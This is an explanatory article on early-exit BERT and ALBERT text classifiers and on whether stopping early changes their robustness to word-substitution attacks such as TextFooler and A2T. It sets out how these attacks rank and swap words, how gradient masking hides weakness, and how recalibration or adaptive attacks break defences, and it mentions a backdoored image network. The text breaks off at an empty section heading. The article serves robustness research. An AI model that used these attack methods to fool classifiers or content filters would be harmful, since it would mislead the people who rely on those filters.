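# Early-exit text classifiers: inference speed and robustness to word-substitution attacks

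## How early-exit classifiers and word-substitution attacks work

A text classifier sorts text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or sport and business for news stories. Developers usually build one by taking a pretrained language model, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and training it a little further on labelled examples. The resulting classifier is accurate but slow, because BERT passes every text through all of its layers, of which the common version has twelve. A short, clearly positive review goes through as many layers as a long, mixed one.

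Early exit saves part of that work. The developer attaches a small output layer, called an internal classifier, to each intermediate layer of the model. After each layer, an exit rule determines whether the model stops and returns its current prediction. An easy text may need three or four layers and a hard one all twelve, so the average computation per text falls.

Other researchers study how to make classifiers fail. In a word-substitution attack, a program replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms until the classifier's output changes, although a human reader would still give the text its original label. For example, someone could use such an attack to get a fake news story past an automatic filter.

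A practical question is whether a model that stops early is easier to fool with word substitutions than the same model run to its last layer. This is hard to test because adding internal classifiers often changes how the developer trains the rest of the network. An early-exit model and its full-depth counterpart (a model that runs every layer on every input) may then differ in their weights as well as in where they stop, and an experiment that compares them measures the combined effect of both differences. Interpreting an attack result therefore requires knowing how each method trains its classifiers.

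### From text to label in twelve layers

BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker token in front. Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from its previous value and a weighted mix of all the tokens' vectors, a step called attention. After one layer, the vector for "bank" partly reflects whether "river" or "loan" is nearby, and later layers build on that. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Global Past-Future Early Exit Method for Accelerating Inference*, cite evidence that the features progress roughly from surface and grammar in the lower layers to meaning in the upper ones.

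For classification, the model uses only the marker token's vector, which by the last layer serves as a summary of the whole text. A linear output layer turns this vector into one score per category, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The category with the highest probability is the prediction.

ALBERT, the other model common in this literature, has the same depth as BERT but uses one set of weights for all twelve layers, which reduces ALBERT-base to 12 million parameters. Sharing weights does not make the model faster, because it still has to run all twelve layers, so early exit can save as much computation on ALBERT as on BERT.

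### Adding and training internal classifiers

The marker token's vector has 768 entries after every layer, so a developer can attach an output layer at any depth. In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) attached one at every layer for their method, Patience-based Early Exit (PABEE). Each of these internal classifiers is a single linear layer, and together they add fewer than 40,000 parameters to ALBERT's 12 million.

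The methods differ in how they are trained. *DeeBERT* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2020) uses two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning, which updates the initial token vectors, all the layers and the last classifier to reduce the loss at the last layer alone. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over the training texts. The second stage freezes everything trained in the first and fits the eleven remaining classifiers by minimising the unweighted sum L₁ + L₂ + … + L₁₁, where Lⱼ is the loss at layer j.

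Because the second training stage does not change the body of the network, a DeeBERT model that never exits early gives exactly the same answers as a conventionally fine-tuned BERT. This allows early exit to be compared with full depth on identical weights. However, the internal classifiers are weaker, because the fine-tuning stage does not train layers 1 to 11 to produce features that a classifier could use directly. Xin and colleagues leave a better balance between the exits to future work.

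PABEE trains everything together. The quantity to minimise is a weighted average of the losses at all n layers:

L = (1·L₁ + 2·L₂ + … + n·Lₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

With n = 12, the denominator is 78, so the last classifier carries 12/78 of the weight, about 15%, and the first carries 1/78, a little over 1%. The weights are proportional to the computation needed to reach each exit. Each layer gets a training signal from its own classifier and all the classifiers above it, so the network differs from a conventionally fine-tuned ALBERT even when it runs all 12 layers. Comparing this jointly trained network with the exit rule on and off would isolate the rule's effect. The more common comparison, with a separately fine-tuned ALBERT, changes both the training and the stopping point.

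The choice of training method can matter a lot, at least for images. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) trained internal classifiers on VGG-16, a standard image network, both with the network frozen and jointly with it. VGG-16 scored 58.6% on their hardest dataset. With at most half the usual computation, early exit reached 44.2% on the frozen network and 56.2% on the jointly trained one. However, joint training is subject to what Laskaridis, Kouris and Lane (2021), in *Adaptive Inference through Early-Exit Networks*, call cross-talk, where the training signals from different exits interfere and the developer has to balance their weights carefully.

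For text, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *PCEE-BERT*, measured how accuracy depends on exit depth. They trained a BERT jointly with its internal classifiers, then made every input exit at one chosen layer. The table shows accuracy on two tasks: MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, where it classifies the sentiment of film reviews.

| Exit layer for all inputs | MNLI | SST-2 |
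|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| 6 | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 91.2% |
| 12 (ordinary BERT-base) | 83.1% | 91.3% |

The last three layers add almost no accuracy on average, and Kaya and colleagues argue that late layers sometimes change an earlier layer's correct answer to a wrong one. But a model that stopped every text at layer 3 would lose ten or more points of accuracy, so the exit rule has to pick out the texts for which layer 3 is good enough.

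### The exit rules

A confidence-based rule stops inference as soon as one internal classifier's confidence is high enough. DeeBERT measures confidence by entropy, H = −Σ p·log p, summed over the category probabilities p. Entropy is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when all categories are equally likely. After each layer, the model computes the entropy of that layer's prediction and returns the prediction if the entropy is below a threshold S. If no layer's entropy is below S, the model returns the last layer's prediction. A larger S makes the model faster but less accurate.

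The Shallow-Deep rule of Kaya and colleagues instead stops when the top probability exceeds a threshold q. They designed it for image networks, and Zhou and colleagues later applied it to ALBERT for comparison with PABEE. If no classifier passes the threshold, the original version returns the most confident classifier's prediction, not necessarily the last one's.

With two categories, a threshold on the top probability is equivalent to one on entropy, because the top probability determines the entropy. With three or more, the two can give different results. The distributions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same top probability, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 in natural logarithms, so DeeBERT's entropy threshold could trigger an exit for the first but not the second.

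PABEE's patience rule uses a counter instead of probabilities. At each layer, the counter goes up by one if the predicted label matches the previous layer's label and resets to zero if it doesn't. The model stops at the first layer where the counter reaches a preset number t, called the patience. If the counter never reaches t, the model uses the last classifier's prediction.

The counter is still zero after layer 1 because there is no earlier prediction to compare. A patience of t therefore requires t + 1 consecutive classifiers to predict the same label, so the earliest possible exit is layer t + 1. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues support this. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, the model used an average of 2.00 layers with patience 1 and 12.00 with patience 11. With the common setting of 6, no text can exit before layer 7, however simple it is.

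Zhou and colleagues argue for patience because softmax probabilities tend to be overconfident and a single shallow classifier can trigger a wrong exit. But the patience counter ignores how confident the classifiers are, so seven that each favour "positive" at 51% satisfy it just as well as seven at 99%. Patience also has to be a whole number, whereas a developer can set an entropy threshold anywhere. On RTE, a small inference task, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 3.24 layers at patience 1 and 4.96 at patience 2. Their method, PCEE-BERT, combines the two ideas by stopping after a set number of consecutive layers with low entropy, whether or not those layers agree on the label.

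PastFuture, the method of Liao and colleagues, makes each prediction by combining the states of all the layers run so far with estimates of the states that the remaining layers would produce. It stops when the prediction's entropy falls below a threshold.

### One review under three rules

Suppose a 12-layer model sorts film reviews into negative, neutral and positive. One review, whose true label is negative, opens with praise and ends in a long complaint. The following hypothetical figures show what the twelve classifiers would output if the model ran all 12 layers.

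| Layer | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Top label | Entropy | Patience counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 | positive | 1.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | positive | 0.94 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.82 | positive | 0.51 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | neutral | 0.93 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.06 | neutral | 0.45 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | negative | 0.86 | 0 |
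| 7 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | negative | 0.82 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 | negative | 0.76 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 | negative | 0.73 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 | negative | 0.70 | 4 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 | negative | 0.67 | 5 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 | negative | 0.61 | 6 |

With S = 0.55, DeeBERT's rule stops at layer 3, where entropy first drops below S, and returns "positive". The Shallow-Deep rule with q = 0.85 continues past layer 3, where the top probability is only 0.82, and stops at layer 5 with "neutral". The patience rule with t = 3 restarts its count at layers 4 and 6 and stops at layer 9 with "negative". A full-depth model also returns "negative", at layer 12.

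Which rule classifies the review correctly depends on the settings, so this example doesn't show that patience is the better rule. With t = 2, the patience rule stops at layer 3 and returns "positive", the same wrong answer as DeeBERT. With S = 0.40, DeeBERT's rule never triggers an early exit, and the model runs to layer 12 and classifies the review correctly. With q = 0.90, no layer passes the original Shallow-Deep test, so the procedure runs all twelve layers and then returns the most confident answer, "neutral" from layer 5. A comparison of two rules' robustness therefore means little unless the experimenter chooses settings that give both rules the same speed or the same clean accuracy.

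### How TextFooler and A2T change words

Most of these studies use TextFooler, an attack that *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced as a baseline. It is a black-box attack, which means the attacker can send texts to the model and see the label and probabilities but cannot access the parameters, as a white-box attacker can. It is also a standard attack, meaning that it is designed only to cause a wrong label and does not take internal classifiers or exit rules into account.

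A word-substitution attack usually has too many possible altered texts to test them all. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, calculate that a text of N words with M possible replacements each has (M + 1)ᴺ − 1 altered versions. For a 20-word review with 50 replacements per word, that is about 10³⁴. TextFooler avoids this search by considering one word at a time, starting with the most influential.

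TextFooler finds the influential words by deleting each word in turn and sending the shortened text to the model. A word's importance is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct label. For example, if the model gives "a beautifully acted film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and 0.60 without "beautifully", that word's importance is 0.35. If deleting a word flips the label, its score also includes the rise in the probability of the new label, which moves the word up the ranking. TextFooler then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, since replacing them tends to break the grammar.

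Next, TextFooler collects candidates to replace the word at the top of the list. It searches a set of word vectors tuned to place synonyms close together, and takes up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, and 1 means the same direction.) It keeps only candidates that have the same part of speech as the original word and leave the sentence close in meaning. To check meaning, it turns the original and modified sentences into vectors with a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and rejects the candidate if their similarity is below a preset level.

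The program then tries the surviving candidates on the model. If any of them changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and the attack ends. If none does, it substitutes the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label, if any of them lowers it, and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the label.

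In an early-exit model, the probabilities that TextFooler uses come from whichever classifier the model exits at. Deleting a word can therefore change both the score and the layer it comes from, and TextFooler cannot separate the two effects.

Yoo and Qi's attack, A2T, ranks words by the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's vector. This requires white-box access but takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas TextFooler needs a query for every word. A2T also checks sentence similarity with DistilBERT, a smaller network than the Universal Sentence Encoder. It processed 1,000 film reviews in 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 seconds for TextFooler.

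### What the studies measure

After-attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack has modified them. Jin and colleagues reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6% while changing 13.9% of the words. Other papers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that change the predicted label. For the Yelp reviews that BERT originally classified correctly, the success rate was about 93%. Both measures depend on the attack as well as the model. Yoo and Qi point out that their success rates look low because they strictly limit which replacements are acceptable. After-attack accuracies from two papers are comparable only if the attacks ran with the same limits.

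The query count is the number of texts that the attack sends to the model for each input. It grows with the length of the input. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 827 for Yelp reviews of about 152 words. An attack that fails has worked through its entire list of words, so a model with higher after-attack accuracy tends to have a higher query count for that reason alone. Researchers often treat a higher count as a sign of a more robust model, which is therefore reasonable only up to a point.

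Speed-up is the total number of layers divided by the average number that the model computes. At 2x, a 12-layer model runs six layers on average. Xin and colleagues instead report the fraction of layers saved, which is 50% in this case. Zhang and colleagues call that fraction "speedup", so their 50% is the same result as another paper's 2x. Counting layers is a reasonable stand-in for time, since Xin and colleagues found a linear relation between layers saved and measured running time. This holds when texts are processed one at a time, as in most of these experiments. In a batch, the computer has to continue until the text that needs the most layers is done, so part of the gain is lost.

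Efficacy is a score from 0 to 1 that measures how early inputs exit a classifier. Hong, Kaya and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *A Panda?* (2020). They plot the share of inputs that have exited against the share of the full computation spent, then calculate the area under the curve with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

Suppose 40% of texts exit a 12-layer model at layer 3, another 40% at layer 6 and the remaining 20% at layer 12. The cumulative share of texts that have exited is 0 up to layer 2, 0.4 at layers 3 to 5, 0.8 at layers 6 to 11, and 1 at layer 12. Each layer takes one twelfth of the full model's computation, and the trapezoidal rule gives the end point half weight, so the area under the curve is (3 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.8 + 0.5) / 12 = 0.54. The average exit layer is 6, so the speed-up is 2x.

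When the exits are evenly spaced, efficacy depends only on the average exit layer. For 12 layers, it equals the fraction of layers saved plus 1/24, here 0.50 + 0.04. A model that never exits early therefore scores 0.04 instead of 0. This is the lowest figure that Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023) report in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, which applies the measure to text classifiers. With a patience of 6, the first possible exit is layer 7, so efficacy cannot exceed 0.46 and speed-up cannot exceed 1.71x.

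### Speed and accuracy without an attacker

DeeBERT's time savings on clean text varied greatly by task. Xin and colleagues cut BERT's running time by 40% on SST-2 but only 11% on RTE, with a loss of 0.6 points of accuracy in each case.

PABEE's results drew attention because the method seemed to have no drawbacks. With patience 6, Zhou and colleagues measured an average speed-up of 1.57x for ALBERT-base over eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language benchmarks including MNLI, SST-2, RTE and MRPC. The average score rose slightly, from 84.4 to 85.1 on the development data and from 80.4 to 80.9 on the test data. The model was also more robust than plain ALBERT to TextFooler.

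The baseline in that comparison was a conventionally fine-tuned ALBERT, so the accuracy gain may come from the joint training, the exit rule or both. BERT showed no such gain, and its MNLI score fell from 84.5 to 83.6 at a speed-up of 1.62x. Zhou and colleagues suspect that BERT's intermediate layers adapt less well because no output layer was attached to them in pretraining. The gain also disappeared when Liao and colleagues ran PABEE on ALBERT at a more aggressive setting. At a speed-up of roughly 2x, the average test score was 83.2, against 84.8 for the full model.

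The 1.57x speed-up looks like the upper end of what a patience of 6 can give. It implies an average exit at about layer 7.6, just above the earliest possible exit at layer 7. Coalson and colleagues, using the same patience and base model, report efficacies between 0.24 and 0.37 on clean text from seven GLUE tasks. If they computed efficacy over twelve evenly spaced exits, that corresponds to an average exit between layers 8.1 and 9.6, or a speed-up of 1.25x to 1.49x. Slight differences between the sets of tasks may explain some of the gap.

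### Where early exit is in use and under study

Early exit best suits services that handle requests one at a time and have to answer quickly. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SlowBERT*, describe its purpose as efficiency on cloud and edge devices (phones, sensors and other small machines close to the user). Zhang and colleagues, in the PCEE-BERT paper, give the example of an online medical service during the flu season. The operator could loosen the exit rule at peak hours, accepting somewhat worse answers, and tighten it at night without installing a different model. Hong and colleagues consider networks split in two, with the lower layers on a small device and the rest on a server, where an early exit also avoids sending data to the server. Researchers design for these scenarios, but the evidence comes more from benchmark datasets than from services in operation.

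By 2025, early-exit methods had spread well beyond text classification. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) cites methods for translation and vision-language models, and *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) applies early exiting to large language models. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) tested one method on classification as well as text generation and vision-language tasks, and obtained speed-ups of 1.70x to 2.10x with a performance loss of under 2%.

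Bajpai and Hanawal criticize the fixed threshold that DeeBERT and Shallow-Deep rely on. A developer normally picks this threshold on a small validation set, and they argue that it can be a poor choice once the incoming texts stop resembling that set. They also object that shallow classifiers are often confident in the wrong label. Their method instead adjusts the threshold as texts arrive, using a second score that estimates how much the model's confidence can be trusted.

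## Arguments that stopping early helps or harms robustness

Stopping early could plausibly help or harm robustness. Late layers sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so a model that stops before them avoids some errors. A rule that waits for several classifiers to agree should also be harder to fool than a single classifier. But each layer where a model can stop is another place it can stop with the wrong answer. The strength of each argument depends largely on how often the internal classifiers make the same mistakes, and most of the evidence on that comes from image networks.

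### Overthinking

Kaya and colleagues say that a network overthinks when one of its internal classifiers predicts the correct label before the last layer. Usually this only wastes computation, but sometimes the later layers change the correct label to a wrong one, which Kaya and colleagues call the destructive effect.

Kaya and colleagues measured the destructive effect, in which an internal classifier is right but the final one is wrong, on a VGG-16 with frozen weights. The network misclassified 41% of the test images in Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 categories. For 16% of all the test images, or about two in five of the errors, at least one of the six internal classifiers predicted the correct label. Across all their networks and datasets, the destructive effect accounted for up to half of the errors. Kaya and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to an object's general shape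 and later layers to details that can mislead. For one photograph of a partly peeled banana, the first classifier predicted "banana" and the last predicted "ice cream".

Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in text. When they ran ALBERT on the paraphrase task MRPC, the error rate rose after layer 10, even though the predictions kept getting more confident. They suggest that this overthinking may also make language models vulnerable to attack, in which case stopping early would help.

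The best evidence in Kaya and colleagues' paper that stopping early helps robustness involves a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network during training. They used a VGG-16 that labelled almost any image "dog" if it had a small white square in the corner. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time, the sixth 38% and the last layer 12%. With a confidence-based rule for when to stop, the same network got 84% of these images right.

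That is a large gain on identical weights, but Kaya and colleagues added the exits after the attacker had trained the network with a single output. In a word-substitution attack on an early-exit model, by contrast, the attacker gets feedback from the exits and can adjust to them.

The 16% figure is also an upper limit, because it assumes an ideal exit rule that always picks a correct classifier if there is one. When the destructive effect occurred, the correct early predictions had an average confidence of only about 0.3, versus 0.6 for other correct predictions, so most of these images went past the exits. The best threshold raised the frozen VGG-16's accuracy from 58.6% to 60.4%, while the ideal rule would have reached 75%. The ideal figure would be even more inflated for a two-category text task, because a classifier that guesses at random is right half the time.

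### The ensemble argument

Zhou and colleagues give a different reason why PABEE should resist attacks. When PABEE's patience is 6, an attacker has to fool seven consecutive classifiers instead of one to cause a wrong early exit, and these classifiers may rely on different features of the text. Zhou and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, a group of models that make a decision together, and use it to explain why PABEE did better than the Shallow-Deep rule in their TextFooler experiment.

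However, an attacker can also succeed by preventing an early exit and flipping the last classifier, whose answer PABEE returns if the counter never reaches 6. Suppose all twelve classifiers have the correct label, and an attack flips only those at layers 7 and 12. The counter is at 5 after layer 6, resets at layer 7 and gets no higher than 3 after that. The model runs to layer 12 and returns the wrong label, although ten of the twelve classifiers are right. Flipping exactly those two may be difficult in practice, but some exit-aware attacks try to break the agreement between classifiers.

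Zhou and colleagues also prove a theorem about when patience improves accuracy. It covers tasks with two categories. Let n be the number of classifiers and t the patience. Each internal classifier is wrong with probability q, and the last one with probability p. Theorem 1 states that PABEE is more accurate than the full-depth model as long as

n − t < (1/2q)ᵗ · (p/q) − p

The proof compares the chance of a wrong early exit with the chance of any early exit. A wrong early exit needs t + 1 wrong classifiers in a row. Such a run starts at layer 1 with probability qᵗ⁺¹. It can also start at any of n − t − 1 later layers, but then the classifier just before it must be right, so the probability for each of those layers is (1 − q)qᵗ⁺¹. The sum of these probabilities is an upper limit on the chance of a wrong early exit. The chance of any early exit is at least (1/2)ᵗ, which is how often t + 1 classifiers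 would agree if they all guessed at random. If the upper limit divided by (1/2)ᵗ is below p, early exits are wrong less often than the last classifier, so PABEE is more accurate than the last classifier alone.

In Zhou and colleagues' example, n = 12, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1. With t = 3, the left side of the inequality is 9 and the right side is 7.7, so the condition fails. With t = 4, the sides are 8 and 19.4, so it holds. It also holds for every larger t, and at the common setting of t = 6 the right side is about 122.

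The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a patience that fails it may still improve accuracy. At t = 3, for example, the condition fails, but the limits in the proof imply that at most 9.5% of early exits are wrong, compared with 10% of the last classifier's predictions.

The theorem is about clean accuracy and is hard to extend to attacked texts, because an attack raises q, each classifier's error rate. If q is above one half, classifiers that agree are more likely to be wrong than right. With independent classifiers that are each wrong 60% of the time, a run of seven wrong answers is about 17 times as likely as a run of seven right ones. TextFooler can raise error rates far above 60%, as it did for BERT on Yelp reviews.

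The proof also assumes independence twice. It multiplies the classifiers' error probabilities together, which is valid only if a mistake by one classifier doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. And it assumes that the last classifier is wrong at the same rate p on texts that exit early as on the rest. But the texts on which seven classifiers agree are probably easy ones, which the last classifier would usually get right too.

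Zhou and colleagues checked the theory with a Monte Carlo simulation of twelve equally accurate classifiers, drawing each one's answer at random as right or wrong. For each patience from 1 to 11, they ran 10,000 trials at each level of original accuracy to find how accurate the individual classifiers had to be for PABEE to match the original model. Patience lowered the accuracy required, and the benefit was greatest at a patience of around 3.

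On real data, ALBERT did best with a patience of 6 or 7. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the assumption that all classifiers are equally accurate, when real ones improve with depth. Another possible explanation is that neighbouring classifiers tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Each agreement would then be weaker evidence that the label is right, so more agreements would be needed before stopping. The simulation can't show this effect because it draws every answer independently.

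### Do the classifiers make the same mistakes?

Classifiers are far less likely to all be wrong on the same text if their errors are independent than if they share errors. Suppose seven classifiers are each wrong on 20% of texts. The probability that all seven are wrong on a given text is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000, if their errors are independent, but 1 in 5 if they are always wrong on the same texts.

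The conclusion of Theorem 1 also fails if the internal classifiers all make the same errors. In Zhou and colleagues' example with a patience of 6, every text would then exit at layer 7 with an error rate of 20%, twice that of the full-depth model, even though n, q and p satisfy the inequality.

An attack will probably produce shared errors, because replacing a word changes the input to layer 1 and so affects the features that every classifier uses. The classifiers at layers 6 and 7, for example, share six layers. *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proposes shared layers as the most likely reason why an attack on one branch of a network also fools another. It suggests that branches with fewer shared layers would be more robust but would need more computation. Early exit relies on shared layers to save time, since each classifier reuses the layers below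 it.

Experiments on images support a position between the two extremes. *NEO-KD* (2023) reports a test on an adversarially trained network with seven exits. The researchers took images that all seven exits classified correctly, altered them to fool one exit, and counted how often they fooled the others. The attacks succeeded 73% to 82% of the time against the targeted exit and 24% of the time on average against the others. If the exits always failed together, these rates would be about the same.

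Attacks transferred much more often between exits that were close together. Those on exit 6 also fooled exit 7 in 42% of cases, while those on exit 1 fooled exit 7 in only 13%. This is a problem for a patience rule, which relies on agreement between neighbouring exits, although seven consecutive classifiers in a 12-layer model cover more than half of its depth. Training every exit to imitate the last one, a common way to improve accuracy on clean images, raised the average transfer rate from 24% to 33%.

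Two other studies of image networks reached nearly opposite results. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a frozen ResNet152 and attacked the last layer. Accuracy hardly fell at the intermediate layers, except at the few closest to the end. Attacks on early or middle layers likewise lowered accuracy mainly at nearby layers. This is the best evidence for the ensemble argument and for the idea that a model could escape an attack by stopping early.

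In contrast, *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* (Haque and Yang, 2023) attacked the last exit of three jointly trained image networks and found that the label had already changed at the first exit in more than 77% of cases. If that count includes images that the first exit misclassified before the attack, part of it is due to a weak classifier rather than to the attack carrying over. The training method may explain much of the remaining difference. Joint training adjusts all the layers for the same task at once, while classifiers added to a frozen network can only use its existing features.

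If the result from image networks also holds for text, DeeBERT's internal classifiers, which are trained on a frozen network, should share fewer errors under attack than PABEE's jointly trained ones. The ensemble argument would then be weaker for PABEE, the method it was meant to support. This is a guess, since image networks are also built differently. The argument might be even weaker for ALBERT because it uses the same weights at every layer.

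### How an early exit can be the weak point

The argument that stopping early harms robustness is simplest for a confidence-based rule. An attacker needs to make only one early classifier confidently wrong, because the model then stops without using the later ones, however good they are. Shallow classifiers' overconfidence, which Bajpai and Hanawal criticise on ordinary inputs, makes this easier.

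Yet the same rule can also protect the model. Take two altered versions of a positive film review, and a rule that stops when the top probability exceeds 0.9:

| | Layer 3 | Layer 12 | Early-exit answer | Full-depth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | negative, 0.93 | positive, 0.80 | negative (wrong) | positive (right) |
| Version B | positive, 0.95 | negative, 0.70 | positive (right) | negative (wrong) |

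Version A fools only the early-exit model, while Version B fools only the full-depth model because the early-exit model returns the right answer before reaching the layer that fails. Each model is therefore vulnerable to some attacks that fail on the other, even when the two have identical weights.

Stopping early can harm or help robustness in real image networks. Haque and Yang designed an attack that changes the label at every early exit but not at the last layer, so stopping early gives the wrong label. Stopping early helped with most of Kaya and colleagues' backdoored images, which were classified correctly at an earlier exit but misclassified at the last layer.

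On a fixed set of altered texts, the accuracies of the early-exit model and the full model can differ by no more than the share of texts on which the exit and the last layer give different labels. If the labels differ on 5% of the texts, the gap is at most 5 points. This limit no longer applies when an attacker runs a separate search against each model, because the searches will find different texts. An input counts as broken if even one permitted alteration works, so the result depends on how many inputs have such an alteration and whether the search finds it. Neither can be worked out from the exit rule alone, so theory doesn't settle whether stopping early helps or harms robustness.

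### Gradient masking

Even an experiment can give the wrong answer if the attack searches badly. Most attacks look for small changes that bring the model closer to an error and then build on them. If the model gives a poor signal about which changes help, the attack may fail even though many successful changes exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied this problem in image classifiers. A defence causes gradient masking when it has no useful gradients for an attacker to follow. Seven of nine defences presented at one leading conference relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

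An exit rule could accidentally interfere with attacks that rely on gradients. A2T, for example, uses the gradient of the loss to choose which words to replace, but a threshold or a patience counter has no usable gradient. A2T can therefore calculate how a word affects the classifier at the current exit, but not whether changing the word would make the model exit at a different layer.

A change of exit layer can also distort the word ranking in TextFooler, which doesn't need gradients. Suppose a model stops when its top probability exceeds 0.9, and it classifies a review as positive at layer 4 with a probability of 0.95. TextFooler deletes the word "superb" to measure its importance. The probability at layer 4 falls to 0.85, so the model continues and exits at layer 5 with a probability of 0.97. TextFooler therefore computes an importance of 0.95 − 0.97 = −0.02 and puts the word near the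 bottom of the ranking, even though deleting it lowered the probability at layer 4 by 0.10.

As long as the review exits early with the correct label, the threshold also limits the scores the attacker sees to probabilities between 0.9 and 1, even if some of the classifiers are close to switching labels. A patience rule doesn't impose this minimum, but the score can still jump from one layer's probability to another's.

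For text classifiers without early exits, there is direct evidence that a narrow range of scores can ruin an attack. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made a film-review classifier based on DeBERTa (a relative of BERT) extremely confident by dividing its raw scores by a small number, called the temperature, before the softmax. This pushes the top probability towards 1 but never changes the predicted label, so the model was exactly as easy to fool as before. But its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

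The attacker can undo this by rescaling the model's probabilities. Raina and colleagues chose a new temperature to fit the probabilities to a set of labelled examples, ran TextFooler on the rescaled model, and tested the resulting texts on the original model, whose accuracy returned to 17.8%.

They also showed that the illusion can arise by accident. Rescaling the gradients during training made the model overconfident and raised its accuracy under TextFooler attack to 47.2%, but after calibration that accuracy was 18.8%. Training internal classifiers jointly may also change the model's confidence, so a comparison between PABEE and a conventionally fine-tuned ALBERT needs the same calibration check before any difference is credited to the exit rule.

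### Telling masking from robustness

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing because of masking. One is that random changes cause errors that the attack misses. Another is that an attack with less access to the model does better than one with more. The table adapts some of these signs, along with Raina and colleagues' calibration, to an early-exit text classifier.

| Check | Result that points to masking |
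|---|---|
| Run the attack with the exit rule off, then try the altered texts with it on | These texts fool the early-exit model more often than texts from a direct attack on it |
| Replace words at random from the same lists of candidates | Random choices fool the model where the attack failed |
| Relax the limits on which words the attack may change, and how | Accuracy stays well above zero even with very loose limits |
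| Recalibrate the probabilities that the attack reads | Accuracy after the attack falls sharply |

The first check is especially useful because it keeps the weights the same. In the last check, the attacker should rescale only the probabilities that the attack uses, because rescaling the ones that a confidence-based rule uses would change where texts exit, and therefore the model being attacked. Calibration also can't remove the jumps between layers. To remove them, the attack has to take its scores from a fixed layer or from all the internal classifiers at once.

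Athalye and colleagues warn that their signs may not catch every case, so a model can pass all of these checks and still be vulnerable. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, is a stronger test. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's work shows how much difference an adaptive attack can make. They used their finding about intermediate layers to build a defence that combines the predictions of several layers and uses random noise and several resolutions of each image. Against a standard set of strong attacks, the resulting model appeared to be among the most robust image classifiers available.

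Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in that defence, partly from its random noise and partly from the formula that combined the layers. They replaced the formula with a simple average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the original defence. They also averaged the gradients over many random draws of the noise and ran the attack for longer. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on one dataset and from 48% to 14% on another.

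The noise and the multiple resolutions make this an imperfect test of whether layers fail together, but it still shows the limits of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's original observation. An attack on the last layer may leave the other layers intact, whereas an attack on the average of the layers can fool enough of them at once to succeed. Against a full-depth model, TextFooler and A2T attack only the last layer. Against an early-exit model, they fall somewhere between these two cases because they use the output of one exit at a time.

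Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even adaptive attacks are often too weak. They broke all thirteen defences they examined, almost all of which had already been tested against attacks that the defences' designers considered adaptive. Zhou and colleagues cite one of the thirteen, a method for making the members of an ensemble more diverse, in support of their ensemble argument.

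Tramèr and colleagues recommend that an attack maximise a consistent quantity, meaning one for which a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. In an early-exit model, the probability at the current exit isn't consistent. In the example above, deleting "superb" weakened the classifier at layer 4 but raised the score for the correct label. An attack on PABEE would need an objective that measures progress towards a wrong final answer across all the layers, including the case where the classifiers disagree and the last one decides.

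## Standard attacks on early-exit and full-depth models

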